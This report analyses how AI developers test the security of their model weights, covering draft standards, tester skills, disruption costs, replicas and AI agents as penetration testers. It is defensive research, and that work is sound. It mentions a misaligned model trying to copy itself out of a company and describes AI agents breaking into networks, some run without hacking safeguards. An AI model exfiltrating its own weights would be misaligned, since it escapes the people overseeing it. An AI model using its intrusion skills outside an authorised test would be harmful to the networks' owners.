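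The draft includes SA-11, NIST's control on testing by system developers. In its discussion of the control, which the draft reproduces, NIST mentions penetration testing as one way to examine custom software. But the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add is about the hardware supply chain: detecting counterfeits, verifying where components came from, examining configuration settings and physically inspecting equipment. Elsewhere, they require testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model" for any software that runs in a weight enclave, an isolated zone for systems with direct access to protected models. They don't define what that testing involves.

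A control on accepting new hardware is closer to a usable procedure. It requires a company to test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the host computer can't read their protected memory, that they produce valid cryptographic proof of their identity and state, and that they reject unsigned firmware. Ordinary testing firms can seldom check these properties, so the control would add to current practice. Companies may find it hard to satisfy for now because, according to the draft, commercial accelerators still have gaps in these features.

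The limit on data leaving a weight enclave could be a very good test criterion, and a tester could check it with a large dummy file. However, Thiergart and colleagues still list the right threshold as an open question. They also leave open whether a company's own chief security officer can give meaningful assurance by certifying its buildings. The same doubt applies to testing, because a company that chooses the testers, the scope and the pass mark can make almost any result look good.

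The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, but has no measures specific to it yet. Later versions may need to add them.

### Training and certification for testers

OWASP advises that teams testing AI agents need expertise in both machine learning and offensive security. The UK code similarly recommends independent testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system. Buyers cannot easily tell from either recommendation which testers have those skills.

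The best-known certificates for penetration testers are general. To earn the OSCP, for example, candidates have to break into several machines on a practice network within about a day. This is useful preparation for much of the work of stealing model weights, since one of IBM's routes to a client's models began with an ordinary takeover of the office directory. But the certificate does not assure a buyer that the tester would recognise a checkpoint or know how a scheduler assigns privileges.

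Courses on attacking AI tend to concentrate on the model. Hack The Box, a company that runs practical security training, introduced a course for AI red teamers with Google in 2025. Much of it deals with prompt injection, poisoned data and inputs that fool a classifier, although it also covers the surrounding application and systems.

Testers may not need a certificate in AI security. Bader lists qualifications for CGI's 25-person team in general penetration testing, wireless networks, Amazon's cloud and a French method of risk analysis. None is specific to machine learning, yet a team member wrote one of the few intrusion methods for it. This is only one example and isn't evidence about the average tester. A developer choosing a firm would probably learn more by describing its own training environment and asking the proposed testers how they would try to reach the weights than by checking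 for certificates.

### The new guides against the four conditions

The table shows how well the main documents meet the four conditions, assuming that a tester follows each one faithfully and adds little machine learning knowledge. The entry for the AI Testing Guide relies on mastepanoski's summary of the model theft test, and the entry for Bader's method applies to the training stage.

| Document | Leads the tester to the component | Supplies a procedure that reveals the exposure | Counts as a finding without a CVE | Followed through to the weights |
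|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Partly: lists models among the things attackers look for | No: describes attacks, not tests | Yes | Partly: includes theft, but refers to ATT&CK for ordinary intrusion |
| Bader's method | Mostly for notebooks and experiment servers; not for schedulers or management controllers | Partly: strong on altering a model, with little on reading stored weights | Yes | No: the main aim is to plant a backdoor |
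| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Yes for model storage and registries; rarely for clusters, notebooks and inference servers | Partly: audits of access and download checks, without product detail | Yes, including excessive access that the company intended | Yes for stored models, if the tester doesn't skip the test |
| OWASP AI Exchange, testing page | Rarely: the threat pages describe theft, but the tests concern models, agents and document retrieval | No for weights, though its test for vector stores could be adapted | Yes | No: leaves conventional intrusion to other guides |
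| AISVS | Partly: has chapters on infrastructure and access control | Partly: gives testable requirements but leaves the attack to the tester | Yes: an unmet requirement is enough | Depends on the tester |
| RAND's controls for weights | Yes for systems that store or process weights | Partly: asks for scans, and a tester can derive other checks | Yes: a missing control is enough | Depends on the tester |
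| SL5 draft | Yes for weight enclaves | Only for accelerators, before the company accepts them | Yes: an unmet requirement is enough | Partly: limits how fast weights could leave, but has no test of theft |

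## Whether the gap lies in the methods, the testers or the systems

A working penetration tester might object that good testers can find the valuable files without written guidance. If that is right, an AI developer should hire better testers rather than revise the published methods.

### The case that general methods are enough

The argument against a special method for machine learning has three premises. General methods are technology-neutral, so a model registry is as much in scope as a mail server. Intruders who reached machine-learning systems used familiar steps, such as stolen credentials and lateral movement. Skilled testers routinely practise those steps, so they would find the same paths. A special method would then mostly repeat the general ones and would need rewriting whenever the products changed.

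The public record largely supports the claim about familiar steps. The ShadowRay attackers got in through an interface that had no password, and OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, according to SecurityBrief US. Hawkins lists the common sources of logins for training environments, including file shares, internal wikis, workstations, public code and phishing. A competent tester tries most of these in an ordinary test of an office network.

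However, the public record contains only intrusions that somebody noticed. Cryptocurrency mining slows other people's jobs, so someone is likely to investigate eventually. A thief who reads a checkpoint with a researcher's login leaves little trace if the company doesn't log file reads. The record therefore probably under-represents quiet thefts, which may have followed less familiar routes.

General testing methods are technology-neutral, but using them well depends on the tester's knowledge. The claim that they are enough therefore means that they are enough for a tester who understands the systems, which few people would dispute. The disagreement is over how many testers have that understanding, and what those without it do instead.

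Testers who don't know a system tend to rely on their tools. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues observed ten professionals and found that the weaker ones relied too heavily on automated output without checking it. That habit would be risky on a training cluster, because scanners depend on catalogued flaws and can overlook a problem as serious as Ray's lack of a password.

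Practitioners take both sides, sometimes within the same organisation. OWASP's AI guide leaves conventional testing to other guides. Yet OWASP also wants teams that test document-retrieval systems to know search engineering as well as attack techniques, because many failures in these systems come from faulty configuration, and testers who only send prompts won't catch them. The work of Hawkins's team supports both views, because conventional red teamers found the routes but needed a research project to do it.

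### Ten testers on one network

The premise that a skilled tester would find the same paths is the easiest to check, because Lin and colleagues had all ten professionals test the same live network, which had about 8,000 machines and belonged to a university's computer science department. Each participant received a student account and could spend up to ten hours actively testing over four days.

All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access. Together they found 49 different flaws, but only two appeared in most testers' results, and most of the others were each found by only one or two testers. The two most productive testers each found 13, about a quarter of the total.

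A skilled tester will therefore probably find a way in, but not every way in. Finding one route is enough to persuade a board that the company has a problem, but a developer that wants to close every route to its weights needs to know about all of them, because the next intruder may well take one that the tester missed.

The study probably overstates the difficulty for a tester with a clear objective. The participants were looking for any flaw, and the scoring rewarded technically complex ones, so they had reason to look for different flaws. Ten hours is also short, since most tests last one to two weeks. If people were told to find every account that can read a checkpoint, their findings would presumably overlap much more.

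The network also differed from an AI developer's, and the paper names no machine-learning system among the targets. No public study seems to have compared a general team with a specialist one on the same training environment. A large developer could run that comparison by giving both teams the same starting account and the same two weeks, then counting the exposure points and readable checkpoints each team reported. If the generalists found as many as the specialists, the case for the general methods would be much stronger.

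### What a test can cost a training run

Some obstacles would remain even with a perfect method and an expert tester. Large training runs are commonly synchronous, meaning every processor has to finish its share of a step before any can start the next. A test that disables one machine can therefore stop all of them. Engineers then replace the machine, reload the last checkpoint and redo the work done since that checkpoint.

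As an illustration, take a cluster of 16,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU per hour:

- The cluster costs 16,000 × $2.50 = $40,000 an hour.
- If it saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an interruption destroys 15 minutes of work on average.
- If restarting takes another 15 minutes, the company loses half an hour, or $20,000.

Lin and colleagues put a professional tester's time at about $60 an hour, or $4,800 for two working weeks. Testing firms charge more, but one accident during the test could still cost more than the test itself, so the manager of a training run might understandably refuse permission.

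The refusal is less reasonable given the cost of the whole run. Sixty days on this cluster cost $57.6 million, and $20,000 is about 0.03 per cent of that. Hardware in these centres fails at least daily, so the team already has a routine for restarting. The larger risks are a day-long outage, which would cost $960,000, and damage that nobody notices until the run has continued from it for a week.

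Even an early step such as scanning the network carries some risk. Lin and colleagues warn that large scans can degrade critical services much as a denial-of-service attack does. A company can delay the test until a training run ends, but the tester also needs to examine the credentials that training jobs carry, and an idle cluster has no such jobs.

The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of lost computing time also complicates defenders' decisions about containing an intrusion and recovering from it. An engineer who suspects that someone is copying checkpoints has to weigh that suspicion against losing $40,000 an hour by stopping the run. A tester can examine how such decisions are made without touching the cluster, by asking who has the authority to stop a run and what evidence that person would want.

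### A replica or the live cluster

Testers usually avoid interruptions by testing a copy of the system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, did this with its research platform, which runs in Amazon's cloud. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging deployment, a separate copy for trying out changes. The copy held no real data, and the exercise disrupted no live users.

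The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine and tried to reach other researchers' data. The exercise revealed a chain of five independent steps that let one user reach other users' workloads and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. They judged that the findings applied equally to the live platform, and have since fixed the fault.

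AISI also copied its detection systems into the staging environment. A basic commercial alerting product flagged nothing, while a more advanced one detected some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. A replica can therefore test detection systems as well as preventive controls, though it can't show whether a tired person would act on an alert.

AISI's platform is defined in code, which probably made it easy to copy faithfully. A cluster that engineers have built and repaired by hand over several years is much harder to copy. A replica also leaves out whatever has accumulated on the original, such as a token in an old notebook, a forgotten checkpoint, or access that someone granted before a deadline and never revoked. Many of the exposures in notebooks and checkpoint stores are leftovers of this kind.

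| What the tester wants to know | Replica | Live cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Does the design let one user reach another's data? | Yes, if the copy is faithful | Yes |
| Which real accounts can read real checkpoints? | No | Yes, by looking up permissions |
| Are there old keys and forgotten copies? | No | Yes |
| What would a tampered model file or firmware reach? | Yes, on a small scale | Seldom safe to try |
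| Would staff notice a theft and stop it? | Partly: tests the alarms but not the people | Yes |

Most of the checks that need the live cluster are unlikely to disrupt it. Looking up an account's permissions doesn't stop a training run, and downloading a dummy model shouldn't if the tester limits the download speed. Testers can run the disruptive tests on the replica. Hawkins likewise recommends a non-production environment for tests that replace a client's model with an altered one, because this limits the harm to the business and still tests the protections.

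### Too little hardware and too few specialists

Developers seldom have GPUs to spare for a replica of a GPU cluster. A replica of sixteen machines with eight GPUs each would cost $320 an hour at the price used above, or about $108,000 for two weeks of continuous use. That is more than the cost of five half-hour interruptions of the full cluster. The replica would also be too small to reproduce problems that appear only among thousands of machines.

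Much of the testing doesn't need GPUs. A scheduler, a registry, a notebook server and a checkpoint store can run on ordinary computers with dummy files, which is enough to test whether one user's job can read another's checkpoints. Only a few tests, such as those for container escapes, firmware problems and data left in GPU memory, need the real hardware, and a developer could rent or borrow a handful of machines for those. But few companies make this hardware, so a tester who finds something odd in the firmware has few places to ask.

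The shortage of testers is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have counted how many know both intrusion and machine-learning infrastructure. The indirect evidence is that OWASP asks for both kinds of expertise, but the well-known certificates cover one or the other.

A developer doesn't need one person with both kinds of knowledge. Its engineers know how jobs receive their privileges and where old checkpoints go. A general tester who spends two days with one of them before the test could probably ask most of the right questions. But these engineers are the ones the company can least spare, and they may share the blind spots that created the exposure.

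### AI systems as testers

Since 2025, researchers have used AI agents to run penetration tests with little or no human help. Lin and colleagues entered several agents in the same trial as their ten professionals. Their own system, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model to assign tasks to other models and a separate component to check the results. They scored each flaw by its severity and technical difficulty, and the better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people.

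The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a human tester. The $18-an-hour version beat only five of the ten human testers, and just 55 per cent of its reports were valid.

Those were models from 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. In November 2026 AISI tested newer ones on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and the goal was administrator control of the Windows machines in its research division (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, although nobody had planted a route to that goal. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2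 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Study | Target | Result | Cost of the AI models | Machine-learning systems among the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Live university network | Nine valid flaws; ahead of nine of ten professionals | $59 an hour | None named |
| AISI, research platform | Staging copy of a cloud platform for AI research | A five-step route to other users' data | Under £150 for the model that found it | The platform itself, but no GPU cluster or model store named |
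| AISI, Zero Energy | Simulated, hardened company network | Success in all 23 completed runs by two models | Median of $168 or $429 a run, depending on the model | None named |

Zero Energy was easier than a real company in some respects. Its machines had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also ran without the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results may differ only because "hardened" meant different things in each evaluation.

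Fewer tests compare AI with people than measure AI alone. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, August 2026) describes security exercises from the training company Hack The Box, in which teams using AI worked faster but the top human team solved more. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) gives the best success rate among 19 models that attacked 300 controlled servers, but no human score for comparison.

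In *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, Markovic (2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which suggests that agents handle single stages of an attack well but lose track of which credential opens which machine as they move between stages. On one benchmark, only 31 per cent of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The route from a workstation through a notebook to a registry is this kind of multi-stage attack. The newest models seem to have overcome much of the problem, since Zero Energy also took many connected steps.

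### Whether AI testers widen coverage

AI agents look in more places than human testers do within the systems they are told to test. ARTEMIS began a separate investigation whenever a scan turned up something interesting, whereas one of the human testers noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also broke into an old management controller. No human tester managed to exploit it, because its web page was too outdated for their browsers. Human testers are likely to overlook these controllers on a cluster.

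The best human testers tended to use a flaw to gain further access, while ARTEMIS usually reported it immediately and moved on. In one case, it missed a much more serious flaw on the same machine. An agent that does this might report an open notebook server without checking which checkpoints the notebook's credentials could read.

Lin and colleagues also gave the cheaper version hints, of varying detail, about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found all four at least once, though one only with the most detailed hint. They concluded that the agent could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising what to look for. They made only one attempt at each level of detail, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that a method naming the exposure points would help an AI tester much as it would help a human generalist.

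The software around a model is also part of the method and can matter as much as the model. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only one of the 18 finished breaking into a live network, until a cheap harness, the software that directs a model's work, closed the gap between the models. Incalmo shows the opposite effect. According to Markovic, it reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks, but it found nothing on the university network, which Lin and colleagues blamed on its rigid sequence of tasks. Critics of the older manuals would have predicted that a fixed procedure would fail on an unfamiliar system.

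The objective matters most, because an agent told to test the office network will test it very thoroughly but leave the checkpoint store alone. In Zero Energy, a run counted as solved when the model recovered an administrator's password hash. Many human tests would also stop there, without checking what the administrator can read. On AISI's research platform, the agents were told to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see, and they found a way to do it.

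AI testers make this cheap to correct. If a run costs a few hundred dollars, a developer can afford one for each exposure point. Each run would start from an ordinary researcher's account and end only when the agent has listed the weights that account could read. Somebody still has to write those objectives, which takes about as much knowledge of the systems as briefing a human team.

Someone also has to judge the results. When AISI had models review the platform's source code, this approach produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Only experienced engineers who knew the code could sort them, so the approach took the most human time even though it was the easiest to start. Practitioners seem to have had similar trouble. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a survey in which more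 than three-quarters of respondents said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. AI may therefore ease the shortage of testers while adding work for the few people who understand the cluster.

Running an agent on a live training cluster requires more care than running it on a replica. During the university trial, one researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while the IT department monitored the network. The review that Markovic describes recommends that, before an agent tries a password it has found, testers record its owner, its source and the systems where they may try it. It also recommends that they reverse every change the agent makes. Both precautions seem well worth the delay on a cluster where one password may open every team's checkpoints.

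If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the notebooks, passwords and file listings that the agent reads during the test will normally pass through those servers. A frontier developer can avoid this by using its own model. A smaller developer can run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may be a less capable tester.
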